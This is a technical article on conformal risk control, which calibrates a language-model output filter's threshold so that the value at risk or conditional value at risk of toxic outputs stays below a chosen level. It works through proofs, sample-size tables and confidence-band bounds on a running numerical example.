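# Conformal risk control for tail events: limiting the VaR and CVaR of bad language-model outputs

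## Rare bad outputs and how a threshold is calibrated against them

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that chooses one setting of a machine-learning system, usually a cut-off on some score, so that the loss on future cases stays below a level the user picks. It grew out of conformal prediction, a family of techniques that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. The user needs only a held-out sample of scored cases, with no knowledge of the model's inner workings, and the guarantee holds at finite sample sizes for any distribution of the data. The original method limits the average loss. This is often the wrong quantity to limit for a language model, which can answer nearly every prompt acceptably and still occasionally produce something very bad.

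*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports toxicity scores for outputs from GPT-2, a small and now very old model. The scores have the usual distribution, with most near zero but 4.2% at 0.5 or higher.

Safety training makes harmful outputs rarer but does not eliminate them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-tuned models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B generated one response per request by choosing the most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These requests were deliberately harmful, so the percentages do not describe ordinary traffic.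 But even if each ordinary query had only a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, likewise note that a model can look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests.

### Loss, threshold and tail

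The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad an output is. The example here is toxicity as rated by humans. Human ratings cost money, so developers also use cheaper automatic raters. The machine score is the automatic rating, which is available for every output, and the human score is the human rating, which counts as the true loss.

A filter behind the model passes on an output if its machine score is below a threshold λ. Otherwise the system abstains, meaning it returns no answer, and this counts as zero loss. The loss on prompt *i* at threshold λ, written $L_i(\lambda)$, is therefore the human score if the output passes and 0 if it does not. As λ rises, the filter blocks less, so the loss on any given prompt can stay the same or rise but cannot fall. Nearly everything below depends on this property.

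To calibrate λ, the user takes *n* held-out prompts with scored outputs, called the calibration set, and uses them only to choose λ. Calibration needs only outputs and their scores, so it works on a "black box". Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this term for a model that one can prompt and read without access to its parameters, gradients, hidden states or word probabilities. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, stress that their guarantee requires no assumptions about the language model or the machine score, which may disagree with human raters to any extent. A poor machine score makes the filter less useful, because the filter must block more good outputs to keep the bad ones out, but the bound still holds.

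The assumptions are about the data instead. The calibration prompts and the new prompt must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and some of the results require this stronger condition.

What remains is to say which feature of the loss to limit. Let *F* be the distribution function of the loss at some fixed λ, so that $F(x)$ is the share of cases with loss at most *x*. The quantile function runs the other way,

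$$F^{-1}(p)=\inf\{x: F(x)\ge p\},$$

and gives the smallest level that at least a share *p* of cases do not exceed. Value at risk, or VaR, is one such quantile. For a tail level β,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta = F^{-1}(\beta),$$

the level that the loss exceeds in at most a share 1 − β of cases. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share 1 − β:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 F^{-1}(p)\,dp.$$

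With β = 0.9 the tail is the worst 10% of cases. Both measures come from finance, and both are members of a larger class, the distortion risk measures, which Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, call quantile-based risk measures. Each is a weighted average of the quantiles,

$$R_\psi=\int_0^1 \psi(p)\,F^{-1}(p)\,dp,\qquad \psi(p)\ge 0,\quad \int_0^1\psi(p)\,dp=1,$$

and the choice of the weights ψ decides which part of the distribution matters.

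All the later methods can be tried on the following example. Suppose that at one candidate threshold the calibration set of 1,000 prompts has 900 losses of 0, 50 of 0.1, 30 of 0.2 and 20 of 0.5. The maximum possible loss is 1, the tail level is β = 0.9, and the permitted chance that a bound fails is δ = 0.05. The losses add up to 5 + 6 + 10 = 21, so the mean is 21/1,000 = 0.021. The worst 10% are the 100 prompts with a positive loss, so the CVaR is 21/100 = 0.21, ten times the mean.

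| Measure | Weight on the quantile at *p* | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere | 0.021 |
| VaR at β = 0.9 | all weight at *p* = 0.9 | 0 |
| VaR interval from 0.9 to 0.99 | about 11.1 inside the interval, 0 outside | 0.178 |
| CVaR at β = 0.9 | 10 from *p* = 0.9 upwards, 0 below | 0.21 |

The VaR of 0 is correct, because exactly 90% of the losses are 0 and so no more than 10% exceed it. At β = 0.95 the VaR would be 0.1. VaR depends on where the tail begins, not on the size of the losses beyond that point. If the 20 worst losses were 1 instead of 0.5, VaR at 0.9 would stay at 0 while CVaR would rise to 0.31. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring CVaR when the concern is catastrophic outputs. The VaR interval, an average over a range of quantiles, is for users who cannot say exactly where the tail starts.

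All of these figures describe the sample, and the promise has to be about prompts that nobody has scored yet.

### The rule for average loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, solved this problem for the mean. They use a parameter that makes outputs safer as it grows. Turned round so that loss rises with λ, which is also how Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, write it, their rule is

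$$\hat\lambda=\sup\left\{\lambda:\ \frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\}.$$

Here α is the target level, the highest risk the user will accept, and *B* is the largest possible loss. For each λ, the user adds up the calibration losses, adds *B* as the loss of one imaginary extra case, and divides by *n* + 1. The user then chooses the highest λ for which the result is at most α. If no λ qualifies, the user chooses the lowest setting, where the filter blocks everything and the loss is zero.

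In the running example, the sum is 21 + 1 and the divisor is 1,001, which gives about 0.022. The candidate threshold passes for a target of 0.022 and fails for a target of 0.0215, though the sample mean of 0.021 is below both. The imaginary case adds only about 0.001 with 1,000 prompts. With ten prompts it would add 1/11, or about 0.09, and any target lower than that could be met only by blocking everything.

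The proof uses an ideal threshold λ′, which we could choose only if we knew the new case's loss, $L_{n+1}(\lambda)$, at every λ. This ideal threshold is the highest λ at which the average of all *n* + 1 losses is at most α. Because the new loss is never larger than *B*, any λ that passes the practical rule also passes the ideal one, so $\hat\lambda\le\lambda'$. Loss rises with λ, so the new case's loss at $\hat\lambda$ is at most its loss at λ′.

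Next, λ′ depends on the *n* + 1 cases only as an unordered collection. Fix the collection and forget the order. By exchangeability the new case is then equally likely to be any of its members, so its expected loss at λ′ is the plain average

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}L_i(\lambda')\le\alpha,$$

where the inequality is just how λ′ was picked. (A mild technical condition, that losses be continuous from the left in λ, ensures it holds at λ′ itself. The filter above meets it.) This is true for every possible collection. Averaging over collections gives $\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha$, and the proof is done.

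Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. If the draws are independent, losses are never negative and the probability that the loss jumps at any given λ is zero, the expected loss is also at least α − 2*B*/(*n* + 1). With *B* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, the expected loss is at most about 0.002 below α. When the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction set and 0 for a right one, the rule reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

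### Where the proof breaks for CVaR

Most of the same argument still holds when CVaR replaces the mean. An imaginary worst-case loss still makes the practical rule the stricter one. Given the collection, the new loss at λ′ is still a random draw from *n* + 1 known numbers, and one can require their CVaR to be at most α. The problem is the final step, which averages over collections.

Suppose only two collections of losses can occur, each half the time. In the first, 15% of the losses are 0.2 and the rest are 0. In the second, 5% are 0.4 and the rest are 0. At β = 0.9, CVaR is the average of the worst 10% of losses, which is 0.2 for each collection. When the randomness of the calibration sample counts as part of the risk, the two collections are pooled. The mixture has 2.5% of its losses at 0.4 and 7.5% at 0.2, so its CVaR is 0.25, which exceeds a limit of 0.2 that both collections meet. The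 mean loss of the mixture is 0.025, the average of the two collections' means of 0.03 and 0.02.

This is because the worst 10% of the mixture is made up of the worst 15% of the first collection and the worst 5% of the second, not the worst 10% of each. Averaging the parts' expected losses, weighted by their shares of the mixture, gives the mixture's expected loss, but averaging their CVaRs in the same way does not generally give its CVaR. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, contrasting methods that rely on the linearity of expectation with CVaR, which is a nonlinear function of the loss distribution.

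Angelopoulos and colleagues could handle VaR, because limiting a quantile means limiting the probability of exceeding a level, and that probability is the expectation of a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1. They wrote that it was unclear whether a guarantee of this kind was possible for CVaR and the wider class. Yeh and colleagues have since given what they call a partial answer, using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which expresses CVaR as a minimum over expectations.

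### Three kinds of guarantee

The bound just proved is an average guarantee, often called marginal. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the average is over the calibration data and the new case together. Someone who calibrates only once can therefore get a threshold whose expected loss is above the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks gut polyps in medical images, with *n* = 1,000 and α = 0.1, where the loss was the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114 between splits. If the losses were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits came out above 0.1. Some of the spread is noise from the 781 images used for checking and has nothing to do with the threshold.

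A high-probability guarantee is a promise about the one threshold the user ends up with. Write $R(\lambda)$ for the true risk at a fixed λ, whether that is the mean loss or a tail measure. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, ask for

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability is over calibration samples and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With δ = 0.05, at most one sample in twenty leads to a threshold whose risk exceeds α. In that unlucky case the guarantee puts no limit on the excess.

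A guarantee that holds on average over calibration samples does not easily convert into one that holds for most of them. From an average guarantee of 0.022, Markov's inequality, the standard tool, shows only that the true mean loss is at most 0.44 for 95% of calibration samples, which is too weak to be useful here.

An asymptotic guarantee has the high-probability form but holds only in the limit:

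$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}P\big(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

An asymptotic guarantee ensures confidence 1 − δ only as the sample size *n* grows without limit, so at any actual *n* the true confidence may fall short by an unknown amount. Bates and colleagues give an asymptotic guarantee for settings where no finite-sample bound is available, and the central theorem of Chen and colleagues (2025) is also asymptotic.

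The running example compares them when the risk is the mean loss. The last three rows use an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the data that is at least as large as the true risk with probability 1 − δ (only approximately in the final row). The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality and equals the sample mean plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, here 0.021 + 0.039.

| Guarantee on the mean loss | Lowest target the example threshold meets |
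|---|---|
| Average | 0.022 |
| High-probability, simple Hoeffding bound | 0.060 |
| High-probability, tighter form of Hoeffding's bound | 0.034 |
| Asymptotic, normal approximation | 0.025 |

Bates and colleagues also derive the tighter form, and the drop from 0.060 to 0.034 on the same data comes entirely from the choice of inequality. In practice they recommend a third bound, by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which adapts to the variance of the losses. The asymptotic figure may be too optimistic here, because it treats the sample mean as normally distributed when twenty of the 1,000 prompts account for almost half of the total loss. The CVaR estimate at β = 0.9 depends entirely on the worst hundred prompts.

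### Why a bound at each single threshold is enough

An upper confidence bound holds for a λ fixed in advance, but the user computes it at many values of λ and picks one because its bound looks good. Ordinarily this makes the chosen bound unreliable, because with enough candidates some bound will be too low by luck, and the user will tend to pick that one.

The blunt remedy is to split δ among the candidates. With 100 thresholds, each bound must then hold with probability 1 − 0.0005, and the Hoeffding margin in the running example grows from 0.039 to 0.062. Where risk rises with λ, none of this is necessary. Bates and colleagues choose the threshold as follows, again turned round to match rising loss:

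$$\hat\lambda=\sup\big\{\lambda:\ \hat R^+(\lambda')<\alpha\ \text{ for all }\lambda'\le\lambda\big\},$$

with $\hat R^+(\lambda)$ the upper confidence bound at λ. The user starts from the filter that blocks everything, opens it step by step, and stops where the bound first reaches α. It does not matter if the bound dips below α again further up.

Let λ* be the highest threshold whose true risk is acceptable. Its value is unknown, but it depends only on the population, not on the calibration sample. If the true risk is continuous in λ, it equals α at λ*. Suppose the procedure fails, so that $R(\hat\lambda)>\alpha$. Because risk rises with λ, $\hat\lambda$ must lie above λ*. The user therefore passed λ* while raising the threshold, which means the bound there was below α. But the true risk at λ* is α, so the bound was wrong at λ*. Because λ* is fixed in advance, this happens with probability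 at most δ, and so the procedure fails with probability at most δ.

The user can try any number of thresholds without correcting for multiple testing, because a failure always involves a false bound at the same threshold. This argument requires the loss to move in only one direction as λ increases. If the loss both rises and falls, the bound has to hold at many thresholds at once. The exchangeability proof also fails, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) derives the resulting excess risk.

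This argument does not depend on *R* being a mean. Bates and colleagues state it for any risk that is continuous and monotone in λ and has a valid bound at each λ. Tail measures qualify if they are also continuous. When each prompt's loss is nondecreasing in λ, so is every quantile of the loss, and so is any average of quantiles with non-negative weights, including CVaR. The difficulty that stopped the exchangeability proof therefore does not arise for high-probability guarantees, and the remaining task is to find a good upper confidence bound on VaR or CVaR at a single fixed λ.

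## Value at risk: limiting how often the loss exceeds a level

VaR at tail level β is at most α exactly when the loss exceeds α in at most a fraction 1 − β of cases. At a fixed threshold, the user can therefore get a good upper bound for VaR by counting the calibration losses that exceed α.

The equivalence follows from the definition of VaR as the smallest level *x* with $F(x)\ge\beta$. If the loss exceeds α in at most a share 1 − β of cases, then $F(\alpha)\ge\beta$, so the smallest such level, $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$, is at most α. Conversely, if α is at least $\mathrm{VaR}_\beta$, then $F(\alpha)\ge F(\mathrm{VaR}_\beta)\ge\beta$, because *F* never decreases.

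Angelopoulos and colleagues use this to replace the original loss with a yes/no loss, which is 1 if $L_i(\lambda)>\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. Its average is the exceedance rate. As λ rises it can only switch from 0 to 1, and its largest value is 1, so the rule for average loss applies unchanged with 1 − β as the target:

$$\hat\lambda=\sup\left\{\lambda:\ \frac{\#\{i:L_i(\lambda)>\alpha\}+1}{n+1}\le 1-\beta\right\}.$$

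The user now picks two numbers: α says how bad is too bad, and 1 − β says how often is too often.

The toxicity filter's threshold depends on the bad outputs, which are the calibration outputs with a human score above α, sorted by machine score. With *n* = 1,000 and β = 0.97, the filter may pass at most 29 of them, because (29 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.03 and (30 + 1)/1,001 is just over. The threshold goes at the machine score of the 30th bad output, assuming no ties. If there are fewer than 30 bad outputs, the filter can pass everything.

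This gives an average guarantee that the new loss exceeds α with probability at most 1 − β. The averaging step that fails in the CVaR proof is valid here, because if each collection has at most 3% of its losses above α, then so does any mixture of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention as an advantage that the user does not have to choose δ.

The exceedance rate is also taken over all prompts, including those where the system abstains. If the filter blocks half of all outputs, a rate of 3% means 6% of the answers people see are bad.

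### An exact bound for a single calibration sample

For a high-probability guarantee, suppose the calibration prompts are independent draws and the true exceedance rate at some fixed threshold is *p*. The number of exceedances *S* then has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, $p^+$, is the rate at which a count of *S* or fewer would have probability exactly δ:

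$$\sum_{j=0}^{S}\binom{n}{j}(p^+)^j(1-p^+)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

If the true rate were above $p^+$, a count this low would have probability less than δ. The bound can therefore fall below the true rate only if the count is in the lowest part of its distribution, which happens with probability at most δ. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) call the corresponding test exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a general inequality. They note that for yes/no losses it is typically much sharper than one based on Hoeffding's inequality.

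In the running example with α = 0.2, 20 of the 1,000 losses exceed α (the 30 losses of exactly 0.2 do not count). The rule for the average guarantee gives 21/1,001, or about 0.021, so the candidate threshold passes for VaR levels up to β = 0.979. The 95% Clopper–Pearson bound is about 0.029, so VaR at level 0.971 is at most 0.2 with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's simple bound is looser, at 0.059, and gives this guarantee only up to β = 0.941.

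The same calculation works at the other loss levels in the example.

| Loss level α | Losses above α | Rate in the average rule | Highest β that passes | 95% upper bound | Highest β certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.101 | 0.899 | 0.117 | 0.883 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.051 | 0.949 | 0.063 | 0.937 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.021 | 0.979 | 0.029 | 0.971 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.003 | 0.997 |

The sample VaR at β = 0.9 was 0, but neither guarantee supports a limit of 0 at that β. The lowest loss level in the table that works is 0.1.

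The user can also fix β and use the order statistics $L_{(1)}\le\dots\le L_{(n)}$ to find a loss level. Let *k* be the smallest number for which a binomial count with *n* trials and success probability β is at least *k* with probability at most δ. Then $L_{(k)}$ is an upper confidence bound on VaR. This bound is too low only if at least *k* calibration losses lie below the true VaR, and each loss does so with probability at most β. For *n* = 1,000, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, *k* is 916. The sample VaR is the 900th smallest loss, which is 0, and the 916th is 0.1, which agrees with the table.

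β has to be fixed in advance for this. Each 95% bound in the table is valid on its own, but if someone wants all four to hold at once, the simple guarantee is only 80%. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) has this problem with optimisation algorithms. It bounds the exceedance rate at *N* preset error levels, looks for the lowest level that gives the desired quantile, and pays for the search by lowering the confidence from 1 − δ to 1 − *N*δ. When the user wants one quantile and has fixed β, the order statistic gives the level directly and needs no such correction.

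Snell and colleagues compared the order-statistic bound with alternatives on MS-COCO, a photo dataset in which a model has to identify objects. Over 1,000 random trials with δ = 0.05, the order-statistic method guaranteed a VaR of at most 0.166 on average, and the VaR on test data was 0.132. Two methods that bound the whole loss distribution gave bounds of 0.179 and 0.287. A method designed for the mean gave a bound of 0.968, which is close to no guarantee because the loss cannot exceed 1.

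### From the bound to a threshold

The upward search for λ works as it does for the mean, with $p^+$ as the upper confidence bound and 1 − β as the target. The search requires a risk that is continuous in λ, and VaR can jump, for instance from 0 to 0.1 when a few more outputs get through. The exceedance rate does not jump if the machine scores have a continuous distribution, so it is safer to track.

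In the recipe above, with *n* = 1,000 and β = 0.97, the filter can pass at most 20 bad outputs under the 95% guarantee, instead of 29. The running example has exactly 20 losses above 0.2, so it just meets this limit.

For a filter whose loss rises with λ, this stricter threshold still keeps the average exceedance rate at or below 0.03, because for any ordinary choice of δ the high-probability rule picks a threshold at or below the one from the average rule. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024) gives a general conversion for yes/no events, but it is far too pessimistic for such a filter. If the failure rate is at most *r* with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration samples, the average failure rate is at most *r* + δ − *r*δ, which allows for an unlucky sample that leads to failure every time. With *r* = 0.03 and δ =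 0.05, that bound is 0.0785.

### How many clean cases are enough

When no calibration loss exceeds α, the binomial sum has a single term, $(1-p^+)^n=\delta$. VaR at level β is then certified to be at most α as soon as

$$\beta^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\beta}.$$

If the true exceedance rate were 1 − β or more, the probability that none of *n* losses exceeded the level would be at most $\beta^n$. The average rule requires only that 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 1 − β.

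| Tail level β | Average guarantee, no exceedance | 95% confidence, no exceedance | 95% confidence, one exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At 95% confidence, the user needs about 3/(1 − β) cases with no exceedance, because ln 20 is close to 3. Each additional 9 in β multiplies the sample by ten, so certifying a rate of one bad output in a million would take about three million human-rated prompts with no exceedance. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer cases. At β = 0.99, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the requirement from 299 to 688.

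These are the smallest samples that can succeed, and a single bad output raises the required size by more than half. The cases must also be independent, and ten responses to each of thirty prompts are not 300 independent draws from the population of prompts.

### Settings that have no natural order

The upward search works for a filter threshold because the threshold has a safe end and a risky end. Other settings, such as a combination of several decoding parameters, may have no such order. *Quantile Learn-Then-Test* (Farzaneh, Park and Simeone, 2024) controls VaR in this case by testing each candidate setting separately. It computes a p-value for each candidate, which is the smallest error probability at which the upper bound on its VaR is no higher than α. With a Bonferroni correction, it keeps the candidates whose p-value is below δ divided by the number of candidates. With probability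 at least 1 − δ, every setting it keeps meets the VaR limit, so the user can choose among them on other grounds. If the user can rank the candidates beforehand from most to least likely to be safe, a sequential version tests them in that order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure.

With 256 candidates and δ = 0.05, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of clean cases needed from 29 to 82 at β = 0.9, and from 299 to 850 at β = 0.99.

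Farzaneh and colleagues also use a looser quantile bound than the binomial one. Their formula comes from work by Howard and Ramdas on sequential estimation, where a bound has to remain valid as data keep arriving. For 1,000 cases, β = 0.9 and an error probability of 0.05, their bound is roughly the 947th smallest loss, while the binomial bound is the 916th. At β = 0.99, their formula gives no bound until the sample reaches about 3,000 cases. For a calibration set of fixed size, the binomial bound seems the better choice.

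Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on a wireless scheduler, a program that decides which users' data packets a base station sends next. They chose from 256 configurations, with a delay limit of 10 milliseconds. The configuration they selected by controlling the mean had an average delay under the limit, but its 90th percentile was over it. Controlling the 90th percentile instead kept that percentile under the limit and also gave a lower average delay. The comparison illustrates the difference between the two targets, but it uses only one calibration dataset, so it cannot show how often either guarantee fails.

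### What VaR leaves out

Two filters can have the same VaR even when one has much larger losses in the tail. Suppose that under both filters, 90% of prompts have a loss of 0 and 7.5% have a loss of 0.2. The remaining 2.5% have a loss of 0.25 under filter A and a loss of 1, the worst possible, under filter B. The filters have the same VaR at every β up to 0.975, and at 0.97 it is 0.2. CVaR at 0.97 is about 0.24 for A and 0.87 for B.

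A user who counts only how often the loss exceeds 0.2 cannot tell the two filters apart, even with more calibration data. The yes/no loss is 1 whether the original loss is 0.25 or 1, so the counts for the two filters have the same distribution at any sample size. Calibrating on the count can even favour the worse filter, because blocking ten outputs with a loss of 0.25 reduces the count by more than blocking nine with a loss of 1.

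Snell and colleagues describe VaR as the maximum loss after excluding a share 1 − β of "high-loss outliers". Excluding them is reasonable for network packets if a packet that is 2 milliseconds late is as bad as one that is 200 milliseconds late. With a language model, the excluded cases may be the ones the filter is meant to catch.

A user can partly make up for this by setting α at a level that no output should cross and β very close to 1, which requires the sample sizes given above. Even then, the guarantee does not limit how far losses can exceed α. A run of 299 clean prompts certifies with 95% confidence that the VaR at 0.99 is at most α, but the CVaR at 0.99 could still be almost 1, because nearly all of the worst 1% of outputs could have the maximum loss.

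A VaR bound does give some information about CVaR at a lower tail level, provided the loss has a known maximum. In the running example, with 95% confidence, at most 2.9% of losses exceed 0.2. In the worst case all of these equal 1 and the other 7.1% of the worst tenth equal 0.2, so CVaR at 0.9 is at most

$$\frac{0.071\times0.2+0.029\times1}{0.1}\approx0.43.$$

The bound is about twice the sample CVaR of 0.21, partly because it uses a single loss level and counts every loss above 0.2 as 1, although the largest loss in the sample is 0.5. Bounds that hold at several levels at once would let the user replace many of those 1s with smaller numbers.

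## Quantile risk control: bounding the whole loss distribution

The bound of 0.43 on CVaR in the running example used a single loss level. Quantile risk control, introduced by Snell and colleagues, bounds the share of losses above every level at once. It constructs a curve that, with probability at least 1 − δ, lies below the true distribution function *F* everywhere. The curve gives an upper bound on each quantile of the loss, and averaging those bounds over the worst 10% gives an upper bound on CVaR at 0.9.

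### From a band to a bound on CVaR

Call the curve *G*, the lower confidence band. Suppose *G* lies below *F* and reaches height *p* at some loss *x*. Then *F* is at least *p* there too, so at least a share *p* of all losses are at most *x*, and the true *p*-quantile is no higher than *x*. This holds at every *p*, so $F^{-1}(p)\le G^{-1}(p)$ throughout. Averaging with non-negative weights preserves the inequality:

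$$R_\psi(F)=\int_0^1\psi(p)F^{-1}(p)\,dp\ \le\ \int_0^1\psi(p)G^{-1}(p)\,dp.$$

To build *G*, the user sorts the calibration losses and gives each rank *i* a height $b_i$, chosen so that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$F(L_{(i)})\ge b_i\quad\text{for all } i=1,\dots,n.$$

Between two neighbouring losses, we know only that *F* does not fall, so *G* stays flat. Above the largest observed loss, *G* stays at $b_n$ until the maximum possible loss *B*, where it jumps to 1. The method therefore assigns the loss *B* to a share 1 − $b_n$ of future cases, even if no calibration loss came near it. If the loss had no known maximum, the bound on CVaR would be infinite.

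The heights do not depend on *F*. If *F* is continuous and *L* is a random loss, then $F(L)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because 30% of losses fall below the 30% quantile, and likewise for every other quantile. The values $F(L_{(1)}),\dots,F(L_{(n)})$ therefore behave like *n* sorted uniform random numbers, whatever the loss distribution is. Ties, such as the 900 zeros in the running example, can only raise these values, so the guarantee still holds, provided the draws are independent. The heights still have to be chosen, and the choice determines how tight the CVaR bound is.

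### The DKW band: the same width everywhere

The simplest choice puts every height the same distance below the sample's own distribution function. Let $\hat F_n(x)$ be the share of calibration losses that are at most *x*. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, in its one-sided form, is

$$P\Big(\sup_x\big[\hat F_n(x)-F(x)\big]>\varepsilon\Big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, valid for δ up to 1/2, and the heights are $b_i=i/n-\varepsilon$.

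With *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.039. Think of the worst 10% of cases as 100 units, each standing for one prompt in a thousand. In the sample these units contain 50 losses of 0.1, 30 of 0.2 and 20 of 0.5. Lowering the curve by 0.039 pushes about 39 units of 0.1 out of the tail at the bottom and brings in 39 units of maximum loss at the top. This leaves 11 units at 0.1, 30 at 0.2, 20 at 0.5 and 39 at 1, so

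$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}\le\frac{11\times0.1+30\times0.2+20\times0.5+39\times1}{100}\approx0.56.$$

The sample CVaR is 0.21, and almost 70% of the bound comes from maximum losses that nobody observed.

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, write this bound in closed form. In the present notation, when ε is smaller than 1 − β,

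$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\le\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\Big)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\beta+\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\beta}\,B,$$

where the hat marks the CVaR of the sample. The bound mixes the sample's CVaR further out in the tail with the maximum loss, and the weight on the maximum is the share of the tail that the band's width covers. Once ε reaches 1 − β, the bound is just *B*. For 1,000 prompts this happens at about β = 0.961, so the DKW band gives no information about the worst 3% of outputs.

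The width of the DKW band is also the margin in the simple Hoeffding bound of the first section, so both give the same bound on the mean, 0.021 + 0.039 = 0.060. An error of 0.039 in the distribution function changes the mean by at most 0.039, but CVaR at 0.9 divides the same error by 0.1.

Pariente and Indelman describe this type of bound as tighter than an earlier inequality by Brown, which adds $B\sqrt{5\ln(3/\delta)/((1-\beta)n)}$ to the sample CVaR and requires a continuous loss distribution. This is true at the sample size and tail level of the running example, where Brown's margin alone is 0.45. Brown's bound can be tighter further out in the tail. With 10,000 prompts and β = 0.99, the DKW bound is at its maximum, while Brown's margin is still 0.45 because it depends on the number of cases in the tail, which is the same in both cases.

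### The Berk–Jones band: the same error probability everywhere

A band of constant width suits the middle of the distribution but is wider than necessary in the tail. The number of calibration losses at or below a fixed level is binomial, so the sample share has standard deviation $\sqrt{F(1-F)/n}$. For 1,000 prompts, this is 0.016 at the median and only 0.0044 where *F* = 0.98. The DKW width is about 2.4 standard deviations at the median and almost 9 where *F* = 0.98. *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013) describes the same weakness in the classical Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which corresponds to this band. The test's largest deviations tend to occur near the centre and can mask small but statistically significant ones in the tails.

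The Berk–Jones band gives every rank the same chance of error instead. The *i*-th smallest of *n* independent uniform numbers has a known distribution, Beta(*i*, *n* − *i* + 1), whose mean is $i/(n+1)$ and whose spread shrinks towards both ends. The band places each height at the same low quantile of its own Beta distribution:

$$P\big(\mathrm{Beta}(i,\,n-i+1)\le b_i\big)=c\quad\text{for every } i.$$

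The number *c* is the largest one for which the probability that any height is too high stays at or below δ.

This applies the Clopper–Pearson bound at every rank. If *n* − *i* calibration losses lie above a level, then 1 − $b_i$ is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the exceedance rate, with *c* in place of δ. Unlike the four bounds tabulated for VaR, these bounds all hold simultaneously, because *c* is smaller than δ.

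Dividing 0.05 equally among 1,000 ranks would make *c* equal to 0.00005, but *c* can be much larger because the bounds at neighbouring ranks mostly fail together. There is no simple exact formula, but Moscovich and colleagues give an algorithm that takes about a second for 4,000 cases on an ordinary computer of the time. Moscovich followed it with *Fast calculation of p-values for one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov type statistics* (2020). The user needs to run the calculation only once for a given *n* and δ, since *c* does not depend on the losses.

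An approximation is enough for the running example. *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands* (Weine, McPeek and Abney, 2021) gives a formula for the two-sided version of the test, from which we get a *c* of about 0.0012 for the one-sided band. This value gives the following heights:

| Rank *i* | Loss at that rank | Share of sample | DKW height | Berk–Jones height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
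| 500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.452 |
| 900 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.861 | 0.868 |
| 950 | 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| 980 | 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.963 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.993 |

The Berk–Jones band allows up to 0.7% of cases to exceed the largest observed loss, compared with 3.9% for DKW, but it is slightly wider than DKW at the median. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern for a closely related likelihood-ratio form of the Berk–Jones band, which was tighter than DKW in the tails and wider around the centre.

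The 100 tail units now contain about 25 losses of 0.1, 37 of 0.2, 31 of 0.5 and 7 of 1. The CVaR bound is

$$\frac{25\times0.1+37\times0.2+31\times0.5+7\times1}{100}\approx0.32.$$

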